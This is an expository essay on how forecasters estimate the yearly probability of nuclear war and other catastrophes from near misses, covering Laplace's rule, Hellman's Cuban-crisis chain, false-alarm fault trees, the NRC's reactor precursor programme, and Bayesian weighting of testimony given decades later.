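# Estimating the Probability of Catastrophes from Later Accounts of Near Misses

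## Why forecasters turn to near misses, and what counts as testimony about them

Forecasters estimate the chance of most misfortunes by counting past ones, as an insurer does with house fires. But the count is zero for nuclear war between great powers and for several other catastrophes that governments worry about. Forecasters therefore study near misses, which are incidents that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Many of the best-known near misses of the Cold War became public only decades later, when participants wrote memoirs or gave interviews, or when governments opened their files. An estimate based on near misses therefore usually depends on late accounts too, and on a judgement of how far to believe them.

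### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. By that definition there has been one, which ended with the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, and none in the 81 years since. A frequency of zero over those years doesn't mean the chance of a nuclear war next year is zero. Statisticians call estimating the probability of an event that has not occurred in the data a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives everyday examples, such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality.

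The oldest answer is a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. If an event has happened S times in T trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). Counting each year as a trial, 81 years with no wars gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that the formula assumes every possible value of the yearly chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely before one looks at the record. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without.

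The "rule of three" gives an upper bound, not a best guess. If the yearly chance of war is p, the probability of 81 peaceful years in a row is (1 − p)⁸¹. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives 3.6 percent, which the rule approximates as 3/81, or 3.7 percent. If the yearly chance were higher, a peace this long would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported complication rates of zero to use the rule.

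Both figures depend on debatable assumptions. The engineer Martin Hellman (2021), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, which shortens the run to 71 years and raises Laplace's figure to 1.4 percent. The choice of prior, the set of probabilities one assigns before seeing the data, matters more. Statisticians have several "neutral" priors, and Harold Jeffreys's gives an estimate of 0.6 percent for the original, longer run, half of Laplace's. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues point out that it does when the count is zero. Laplace's prior is a strange one for nuclear war because it puts half its weight on yearly chances above 50 percent.

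Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting in years or months makes almost no difference to next year's risk, but the length of a trial can matter over a longer horizon. The rule gives a 49.7 percent chance of at least one war in the next 81 years if we treat the record as 81 one-year trials, but a one-in-three chance if we treat it as a single 81-year trial. Sevilla and Erdil's correction, which does not depend on how time is divided, gives one half.

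The bigger problem is that both calculations use only one input, the absence of war. The estimate would be 1/83 whether nuclear powers had never quarrelled or had narrowly survived a crisis every year. Winkler and colleagues want analysts to put whatever else they know into the prior. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8 percent. But doctors know that the old agent caused such reactions in about 15 patients out of 10,000, and a prior built around that figure lowers the upper bound to 0.11 percent.

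Nuclear war has no older counterpart to compare it with. Skill at forecasting doesn't make up for this, because forecasters normally learn by checking their predictions against outcomes. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear detonation over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent.

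### The coin that teeters

Hellman proposes a way to get more evidence from the same years. He compares each year to a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war and tails for none. Every toss so far has come up tails, but the way the coin falls is also evidence. If it drops flat every time, that is further evidence that it is weighted strongly towards tails. If it sometimes teeters on its edge before falling, it is probably weighted less strongly towards tails than the unbroken run suggests. In Hellman's view, the coin stood on its edge in 1962 and wobbled briefly on a number of other occasions.

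He draws a parallel with the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so by a count of fatalities it was the safest airliner in the world. That month a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concordes had made so few flights that this one crash made the type statistically the most dangerous. The airlines already knew that the first two steps of that sequence had happened before. Figures available before the crash showed that Concorde tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of tyres on ordinary jets, and that more than one failure in ten had pierced a fuel tank.

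The analogy is useful, but a near miss with nuclear weapons is harder to recognise than a burst tyre. Chatham House (2022) notes a great deal of debate over what counts as one. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), edited by James Scouras, Andrew Bennett works with twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or at least might have considered it, plus thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Some scholars think that no incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war. If they are right, the incidents that looked dangerous may all have ended safely because the safeguards were good.

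### Warning, alert and the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to deter the other from attacking by making retaliation certain. A long-range missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so both sides built early-warning radars, and later added satellites, to detect an attack in time to fire back before the warheads landed. They also kept part of their forces on high alert, with crews able to launch within minutes of an order. According to Baum and colleagues, high alert is supposed to make a deliberate attack less likely, but it makes an accidental launch more likely.

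Most of the incidents in the literature arise from this arrangement. A warning system may report missiles that do not exist, as happened to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in September 1983. One side may mistake the other's exercise for preparation for an attack, which is the worry about NATO's Able Archer exercise that November. An officer out of touch with headquarters may have a nuclear weapon available, as the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 did during the Cuban missile crisis.

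Forecasters often return to the Cuban missile crisis. In the spring of 1962 American nuclear missiles became operational in Turkey. In mid-October the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union was installing similar missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes and then an invasion. They kept the discovery secret for a week, during which Kennedy decided on a naval blockade instead. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot, and another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

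The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. This came out only in 1992. They also did not know that Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, which the American public learned around 2002. Anyone who estimated the odds in 1963 from what Washington then knew would have left out both dangers.

Hellman's collection of statements shows that people who sat in the same meetings disagreed about the risk. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at one in 100. According to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy himself thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered wondering whether he would live out the week. Kennedy's odds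 were for a war, which need not have gone nuclear, so they are not directly comparable with Bundy's. Still, a forecaster who relied only on Bundy would reach a very different number from one who relied only on Sorensen.

### Who speaks, how long after, and with what to gain

Retrospective testimony is an account that someone who took part in an event, or knew of it, gives well afterwards. A contemporaneous record is a document, log or recording that someone made at the time. People often confuse the two because both can reach the public late. On 28 October 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a top-secret memorandum to McNamara that an air attack followed by an invasion was the best long-run course. Historians had to wait for the memorandum, but it is a contemporaneous record because its wording dates from that day and doesn't depend on later memory. The story that B-59's captain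 ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo is retrospective testimony from a member of that crew, and it became public forty years later.

| Source | Who speaks | How long after the event | What the speaker may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir | A participant, unprompted | Usually years, often after leaving office | Reputation, sales, the last word in an old quarrel |
| Interview | A participant or witness, answering someone else's questions | Anything from days to decades | Attention, or a chance to correct a rival version |
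| Declassified file | Officials writing for colleagues | Written at the time, public much later | A win in an internal argument; the agency also chooses what to release |
| Official admission | A government or other institution | Often only once the story is already out | Less damage, or credit for candour |
| Leaked document | Officials writing for colleagues, with a leaker choosing the pages | Written at the time, public when it suits the leaker | Whatever cause the leaker has |

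Real cases don't fit the table neatly. Sorensen's figure is second-hand, since he was reporting another man's estimate. General Mark Milley's role in the last days of the first Trump presidency became public through a book by two journalists, and a spokesman for Milley then confirmed most of the account, so it is both a leak and an admission.

Records made at the time are probably the best evidence for dates, wording and sequence. But people write memoranda to get their way, and they can only write down what they know. American files from October 1962 can't show whether Soviet submarines at the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, because no American knew that they did. On that point, a Soviet sailor's later account is better evidence.

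### How much one piece of evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out what a piece of evidence is worth. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

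Winkler and colleagues give a personal example from medicine. A trial programme was screening newborns for rare metabolic disorders. Its first positive result came after about 13,000 correct negatives, and the baby was the daughter of one of the three authors. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000, so the odds that she had it were 1 to 249,999 before the test. A child who has the disorder tests positive 99.9 percent of the time. Winkler and colleagues used the programme's results and the advice of medical experts to estimate that a healthy child has a 1 in 14,000 chance of testing positive. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.999 divided by 1/14,000, or just under 14,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 18, or a 5.3 percent probability that she had the disorder, so she was still very probably healthy even though the test was excellent.

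That answer depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which nobody had been able to observe directly. If the rate were exactly zero, the baby would certainly have the disorder. *The First Positive* (2000), by the same three authors, calculates that at a rate of 1 in 13,000 the probability falls to 4.9 percent. At 3 in 13,000, the cautious upper bound given by the rule of three, it falls to 1.7 percent. Choosing a high error rate to be safe is therefore incautious for a sick child, because it lowers the estimated probability of the disorder. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use their honest best estimate and leave caution for the decision.

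A late account of a near miss works like the positive test. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that such an account would appear if the incident took place, divided by the chance that it would appear if the incident did not, through faulty memory, embellishment or a motive to invent. If a retired officer would have told the story either way, the ratio is 1 and hearing it should not change anyone's estimate. If the officer would be worse off for telling it, the ratio is probably higher. Silence should be weighed in the same way, since many real incidents may have had no witness who was willing to talk. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) makes the general point that an update has to allow for missed signals as well as false alarms.

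Once the incident itself is reasonably certain, a forecaster has to apply the rule again to the yearly chance of war, by asking how much more often such an incident would occur if that chance were 1 in 50 than if it were 1 in 1,000. The screening programme could judge its test on 13,000 healthy babies, but forecasters have no comparable set of late accounts of near misses whose truth is already known, so they have to use judgement to estimate the lower half of the ratio.

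## How near misses are turned into a probability

Once a forecaster has a list of near misses and has decided how far to believe each account, they still have to judge how likely each incident was to end in catastrophe before they can calculate a yearly probability. Most published estimates that use near misses are versions of the same sum, written in different ways and with very different numbers.

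### The sum and its parts

yearly risk ≈ (1/T) × (r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₙpₙ) + u

T is the number of years over which the n known incidents happened. The reliability of an incident, r, is the probability that it happened essentially as described, which depends on who tells the story and what is in the records. Its closeness, p, is the probability that an incident of this kind, once begun, would end in catastrophe, which depends on how many safeguards remained. The last term, u, is the yearly risk from incidents that never became public.

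Every near miss ended safely, so a forecaster has to judge closeness for a kind of incident, by asking how often similar incidents would lead to catastrophe if they began again and chance could play out differently. Adding up r × p gives the number of catastrophes to expect from such a rerun, and dividing by T gives a rate per year. A low rate is nearly the same as a yearly probability. Baum and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.01 wars a year means a 1 percent chance of at least one war in a year, whereas a rate of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance, because some of the expected wars would fall in the same year.

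A retired officer says that a missile crew almost launched. A forecaster half believes the story (r = 0.5) and thinks that one such incident in ten would end in war (p = 0.1). Averaged over 80 years, the story adds 0.5 × 0.1 / 80, or about 0.06 percent, to the estimated annual probability of war. A well-documented false alarm (r = 1) that had one chance in a thousand of leading to war adds 0.00125 percent. The doubtful story adds as much as fifty such false alarms, so historians' arguments over a few dramatic accounts greatly affect the total.

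### Splitting the path to war into steps

Nobody can look up p for a nuclear crisis. Engineers with the same problem split the path to an accident into steps, because some of the early steps have usually happened often enough to count. Hellman did this in 2008 for a nuclear war that starts with a crisis over Cuba. His course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains where each number came from:

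1. Something happens that could set off a crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events in the 50 years from 1960: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is 6 percent a year.
2. A full crisis follows. This happened in one case out of three, so the rate of crises is 2 percent a year.
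3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon. He put the chance at 10 to 50 percent.
4. Full-scale nuclear war follows. He again used 10 to 50 percent.

Multiplying the steps gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every cause except Cuba.

The last two steps have no history to draw on. For the third, Hellman started from the odds that Kennedy's circle gave, which ran from Bundy's 1 percent to the even chance at the top of Kennedy's range. He then raised the bottom of the range tenfold, to 10 percent, because Bundy and Dillon had not known about the nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield weapons in Cuba, which came to light thirty and forty years later. He had even less evidence for the fourth step. He thought Kennedy's odds might already have referred to full-scale nuclear war, in which case the third step includes the fourth, but he kept the extra factor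 so as not to look alarmist.

Hellman's first two steps reduce to one crisis in 50 years, because the number of events cancels when three events in 50 years is multiplied by one crisis in three events. If he had found six events that could have set off a crisis, but still one crisis, his answer would have been the same. His chain is the sum above with a single incident, where r is 1, T is 50, and p lies between 1 and 25 percent. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman merges the two steps into one rate of major crises, on the grounds that fewer parameters leave less room for error.

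Hellman also uses a shorter method in that chapter. A risk of 10 percent a year is probably too high, since the chance of 66 peaceful years would then be about one in a thousand. He thinks 0.1 percent is probably too low, because it would mean lasting about a thousand years and, at the rate of one major crisis in 66 years, getting through some fifteen crises like the one in 1962. He settles on 1 percent, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

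His lower limit depends on how dangerous one thinks 1962 was. The chance of surviving fifteen such crises is 21 percent if each has a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, but 86 percent if Bundy was right that the chance is 1 percent. In the second case, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent looks quite reasonable, so the shorter route also works only if one has already rejected Bundy's estimate.

By October 2022, the war in Ukraine had changed Hellman's estimate far more than any refinement of the method had. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1 percent to 17 percent.

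### False alarms, which happen often enough to count

False alarms in warning systems provide far more data than crises do. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated how often the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. It used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can lead to an accident.

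In the American system, officers hold a "missile display conference" when one type of sensor gives a first sign of missiles. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, seems to confirm what a satellite has detected, they hold a "threat assessment conference". If they are still confident in the warning, they hold a "missile attack conference" with the president, who has minutes to decide. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either none or two of the second. The United States is not known to have held any of the third kind. Barrett and colleagues know of one equivalent, in 1995, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket and Russia's leaders considered whether to launch.

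For steps that have never gone wrong, Barrett and colleagues start from Laplace's prior. If n alarms have reached some stage and none has gone further, the average estimate of the chance that the next one does so is 1/(n + 2). This is reasonable when n is large. With only one case, such as the 1995 alarm, and no launch, the estimate is one in three, and almost all of it comes from the prior.

Across 10,000 simulated combinations of inputs, the median estimate was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

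These figures depend on alarm rates that were already thirty years old in 2013, because the American command stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues also had to assume that the Soviet and Russian system was the same as the American one. They checked their result against the 37 years since 1975, in which no such war had occurred, but this test is very easy to pass because it rules out only average estimates above 8 percent a year.

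I would expect comparisons within the model to hold up better than the totals.

 simplest example is submarines. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

### Long lists, short lists and borrowed ratios

Hellman's chain and the false-alarm model each cover a few routes to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues tried to list them all and found 14. Six begin with a conventional war or a crisis that escalates, on purpose or by accident. In another four, a government blames another state for a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The last four begin with false alarms. Their model multiplies the rate at which each route begins by the chance that it ends in nuclear war, then adds the results to get the total risk.

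Baum and colleagues matched their 60 incidents to these routes but did not estimate a probability. To do so, they would have needed to know how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that so widely that the team thought any figure would be mostly guesswork. The result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each incident. Without the Second World War, the list has 59 incidents in about 73 years, so the risk was 0.8 percent a year if each had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, but 0.008 percent if each had a chance of one in 10,000. The list is also unevenly complete. The team expected to have found most of the relevant conventional wars but few of the incidents involving nuclear terrorism, and more American incidents than others because the United States is relatively open.

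*Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) uses only two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. They were 21 years apart, and by 2019 another 36 years had passed without a third. If such incidents occur at random at a constant rate, the best estimate of the average gap is 21 + 36 = 57 years. Graves then gives each incident a chance of leading to war centred on 44 percent, with an 80 percent interval from 30 to 60 percent.

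He reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, but his inputs seem to imply more. A 44 percent chance every 57 years is 0.78 percent a year, or about 27 percent over 40 years. The details of the calculation are in an online article and a software package, so the difference is hard to trace from the paper itself.

A closeness of 44 percent per incident is plausible only if the list of near misses is very short. At that closeness, the chance of surviving two incidents is 31 percent, but the chance of surviving 59 is less than one in a hundred trillion. Anyone who proposes a long list of near misses therefore has to accept that most of them were not very close.

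In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, applies a general ratio of near misses to accidents instead of judging how close each case came to catastrophe. He borrows the ratio from industrial safety, where one source reports 50 to 100 near misses for every accident and others he cites report 300, 600 or 3,000. Turchin uses 100, arguing that the hazards with the fewest near misses per catastrophe will dominate the total. He counts about one near miss a year across nuclear war, epidemics and other global dangers, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

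A reader replied with two calculations, both assuming that the world spends 63 years of each century in a cold war. With one near miss a year and one catastrophe per 100 near misses, the chance of nuclear winter is 63 percent per century. With one near miss every ten years and one catastrophe per 3,000, it is 0.21 percent. The results differ by a factor of 300, and Turchin's evidence doesn't show which is more accurate.

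A ratio of this kind depends on what people record. A factory that starts logging every dropped spanner will soon have thousands of recorded near misses per accident without being any safer. Nuclear powers have no common definition of a near miss, and there have been no accidental nuclear wars to compare with the count. Secrecy also makes nuclear near misses harder to count. Turchin guesses that only one in ten is public, but industrial workers under-report too, so a forecaster who multiplies the nuclear list by ten and then applies a ratio based on reported industrial incidents will overstate the risk.

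Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities (2019) averaged other people's estimates and got an annual probability of 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is based on the single wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, along with expert surveys and forecasts, so near misses affect it only to the extent that the experts considered them.

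The second figure is the average of three estimates: 0.9 percent from the false-alarm model, 0.24 percent from a survey of national security experts, and 0.01 percent from a group of forecasters with strong records. The false-alarm model contributes nearly four-fifths of the total. Commenters on the post suggested a geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by orders of magnitude and would give 0.13 percent. Rodriguez warned against putting much weight on the results.

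### Reactor accidents, where the method has a track record

The longest-running use of near misses to estimate a risk is in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. A precursor is an incident that could have been part of a chain of events leading to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt.

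For each incident, the analysts work out a conditional core damage probability, the reactor engineer's version of p. They start with an event tree, a branching diagram of the safety systems that should respond to a fault. They mark whatever failed in the real incident as failed, give everything else its usual failure rate, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. As an invented example, suppose a reactor loses its main water supply, the backup pumps fail once in 1,000 tries, and the emergency injection system fails once in 100. The chance of damage is one in 100,000. If the backup pumps actually failed in the incident, only the injection system was left, and the chance was one in 100.

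A fault can also go unnoticed while the reactor runs normally. If a pump is broken for a month in which nobody needs it, the analysts calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage during that month. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the general threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and calls an incident significant if the figure is at least one in 1,000.

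Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, and found 169 precursors, of which they judged 52 significant. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

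That estimate is hard to check against experience because it was partly calculated from that experience. The 52 significant incidents included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, notes in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that this accident was counted with a core damage risk of 100 percent. It accounted for about half of the total. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten to a hundred.

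Later decades provide a better test. No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years. At the rates in the first report, there should have been between 8 and 20 cases. But Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the same kind of analysis for 1980 and 1981 gave only 0.16 cases per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of cases since 1979 would be 0.7, and the chance of having none would be about 50%.

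So only the second estimate fits what followed. The most likely reason is that the NRC ordered extensive changes to equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, as Minarick and Kukielka had expected when they wrote that their figure would fall. Sattison credits these improvements for the drop between the first two reports, but he warns against reading a trend across the whole series, because the analysts kept changing their models and their rules for choosing incidents.

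Precursors may be better at showing how an accident could happen than how often. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, from the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island, lost part of its water supply. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it, but the gauge the operators were watching showed a rising water level, so they turned off the emergency injection pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised the valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power and was not damaged.

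Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread the same kind of gauge and cut back the same kind of pumps. That reactor had been running at 97 percent power. Nobody closed the second valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, had warned colleagues in February 1978 that the Davis-Besse incident could have uncovered the core had the reactor been at full power, but the company did not pass the warning on to the plants in time.

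Anyone who judged Davis-Besse by its outcome would have set p too low, because low power and a fairly quick diagnosis saved the reactor, and the design guaranteed neither. Even with hindsight, the incident is not among the three largest contributors to the count, which Minarick and Kukielka name as Three Mile Island itself, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

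Reactor analysts have better data than people who study nuclear war. The law requires plants to report incidents, the NRC keeps inspectors on site, and the penalties are severe enough that Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". That keeps r close to 1 and u small. Pumps and valves also fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates, whereas nobody can repeatedly test how a head of state would decide. If the people who ran the programme thought they could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a forecaster of nuclear war should probably allow for at least as much error.

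### What a newly revealed near miss does to the estimate

An old near miss that comes to light is one more occasion on which nothing terrible happened, although most people conclude from it that the world was in more danger than they had thought. Rodriguez points out that many false alarms end in the same way, with officers deciding that the alarm is false because no other system detects an attack. This pattern could mean that the safeguards work, although she calls it very weak evidence.

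A worked example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that all incidents are of one kind and have the same unknown probability p of ending in catastrophe. A forecaster can describe uncertainty about p with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen *a* incidents that ended in catastrophe and *b* that did not. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the forecaster starts with Beta(1, 9), the mean is 10 percent, and every survived incident adds one to the second number.

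Ten survived incidents turn Beta(1, 9) into Beta(1, 19), and the mean closeness falls to 1/20, or 5 percent. If the ten took place over 80 years, and every account is true, the yearly risk is 10 × 0.05 / 80, or 0.63 percent. If archives then reveal ten more from the same 80 years, the mean closeness falls to 1/30, or 3.3 percent. The number of known near misses has doubled, but the yearly risk rises by a third, to 20 × 0.033 / 80, or 0.83 percent.

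| Known near misses in 80 years | Mean closeness after surviving them | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if closeness stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.83% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 12.5% |

The last column shows what happens if a forecaster adds incidents without revising p. At 100 incidents the figures are absurd, because the chance of surviving that many incidents with a closeness of 10 percent is about one in 38,000. With revision, the yearly risk cannot exceed 1/80 (1.25 percent), however many near misses are found. That ceiling comes from the 1 in Beta(1, 9), which represents the single imaginary catastrophe in the starting assumption.

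A single revelation therefore moves the estimate very little. An eleventh near miss raises the risk from 0.625 to 0.655 percent, or to 0.640 percent if the forecaster gives the account a 50 percent chance of being true. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in their model. When they assumed fewer past false alarms, the risk fell by a smaller percentage than the number of alarms, because the estimated chance of each alarm escalating was higher.

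How much the new incidents raise the estimated risk depends on how sure the forecaster already was about p. Beta(10, 90) and Beta(1, 9) both have a mean of 10 percent, but the first represents a hundred imaginary incidents and the second only ten. With Beta(10, 90), going from ten near misses to twenty raises the estimate by 83 percent, while someone who knew p exactly would double it. The discount for survival is large only for forecasters who are very unsure how close the incidents came to catastrophe, as they surely should be about nuclear war. Applying the discount also means treating survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because a bad enough war would leave nobody to make the estimate.

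### When the discount does not apply

The calculation assumed that all the incidents were of one kind. If instead the ten known near misses were false alarms and the ten new ones involved submarine captains out of contact with headquarters, each group needs its own p, because surviving a false alarm is no evidence about how a captain will behave. If both start from Beta(1, 9), each group contributes 0.63 percent a year, so the new incidents double the total risk to 1.25 percent. Even one incident of a new kind would add 0.11 percentage points, almost four times as much as an eleventh false alarm. A forecaster who learns of an old near miss should therefore first check whether it reveals a new way for a catastrophe to happen.

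Safeguards also change, so surviving an alarm in 1960 is evidence about the radars, computers and officers of 1960. If a forecaster decides that only the last 40 years are relevant, and ten of the twenty near misses fall in them, the yearly risk is 10 × 0.05 / 40, or 1.25 percent instead of 0.83. The estimate rises because the forecaster has discarded half of the evidence that incidents usually end well, not because the recent years were more eventful. Discarding it may still be right. Rodriguez found that better sensors have probably made some false alarms less likely, while the spread of digital technology has made nuclear weapons systems more vulnerable to cyberattack.

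The most serious problem is that safeguards can fail together. In calm periods the American command wanted two types of sensor to agree before it expressed high confidence in an attack. According to an account that Barrett and colleagues quote, the command gave intelligence about the other side's intentions the same weight as a satellite or a radar. In a crisis that intelligence would already have pointed towards war, so one faulty sensor could have been enough for high confidence. A president would also have been more likely to believe the alarm. A long run of false alarms that ended well in quiet years is therefore weak evidence about how an alarm would end on a day like 27 October 1962.

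In the false-alarm model with Barrett and colleagues' chosen inputs, the United States and Russia spend less than 0.2 percent of the time in a crisis, but crises account for about half of the risk.

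## How much weight an account given decades later deserves

If a command centre logged a false alarm when it happened, the account's reliability, r, is close to 1. If the only evidence for a near-launch is one retired officer's account, r depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing such a story if the event happened divided by the chance of hearing it if nothing happened. The second chance is usually harder to estimate.

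When an officer describes a near miss decades later, listeners tend to judge the account by whether the officer seems honest. They should also ask how many other people could have come forward with a similar story.

### One story from ten thousand veterans

Suppose 10,000 people served in missile units, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a false or confused story about a near-launch later in life. These people are very reliable by ordinary standards, but the chance that none of them tells such a story is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37 percent. There is therefore a 63 percent chance of at least one such story even if no near-launch happened.

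Now suppose the near-launch did happen, and there is a 90 percent chance that someone who was there talks about it. The probability that the public hears nothing is then 3.7 percent, because the real witnesses must keep quiet (10 percent) and nobody else can tell a false story (37 percent). Some story therefore appears 96 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.63, or about 1.5, so a forecaster who gave the near-launch a 10 percent chance beforehand should raise it only to 14 percent.

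| People who could tell such a story | Chance of at least one false story | Likelihood ratio of hearing a story | r, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 900 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.6 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 10% |

These ratios are for hearing at least one story. If a thorough search among the 10,000 veterans finds exactly one, the ratio drops to 1, because the forecaster should have expected one false story anyway.

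The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. A rate ten times lower would have the same effect as a pool ten times smaller. The first row, where only ten people knew about the incident, probably understates the risk of a false account. Those ten were probably senior, and publishers pay senior people for dramatic stories, so the chance that each of them would tell a false one is likely to be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

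### What other people and old files can add

A second witness can help a great deal. Suppose another crew member would confirm the story 50 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio for the confirmation is 10, and r rises from 14 to 63 percent. But if the second veteran has already heard the first one's version, and would confirm a false story 40 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.25 and r rises to 17 percent.

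Experiments suggest that the second case is common. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes a study by Gabbert and colleagues in which witnesses discussed an event with someone else who had seen it. Afterwards, 71 percent of them reported details that were not in the event they had watched. Whoever speaks first has the most influence. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* describes an early experiment in which pairs of people took turns answering questions about a list of words, and the first person's answers strongly biased the second's. According to *Blame Conformity*, witnesses in several real cases also repeated a co-witness's mistakes in their legal testimony.

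Discussion can also remove errors. When researchers interviewed two witnesses together, the pair's testimony was more accurate. So two veterans who have talked at reunions for thirty years may well give a better account than either would alone, but a forecaster should count them as little more than one witness. It therefore helps to know when each first told the story and what they had read or heard by then.

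A document can corroborate an account as a second witness would, provided that someone wrote it before the story existed and the teller had no access to it. Suppose a veteran gives the date of an alert, and a log that was still secret at the time shows an alert on that day. If a truthful witness would get the date right 70 percent of the time, and someone with a false story would get it right 5 percent of the time, the match has a likelihood ratio of 14. A wrong date has a ratio of 0.3/0.95, or about a third, so it counts against the story much less than a correct date counts in its favour. If the log was already in a public archive, the match is very weak evidence.

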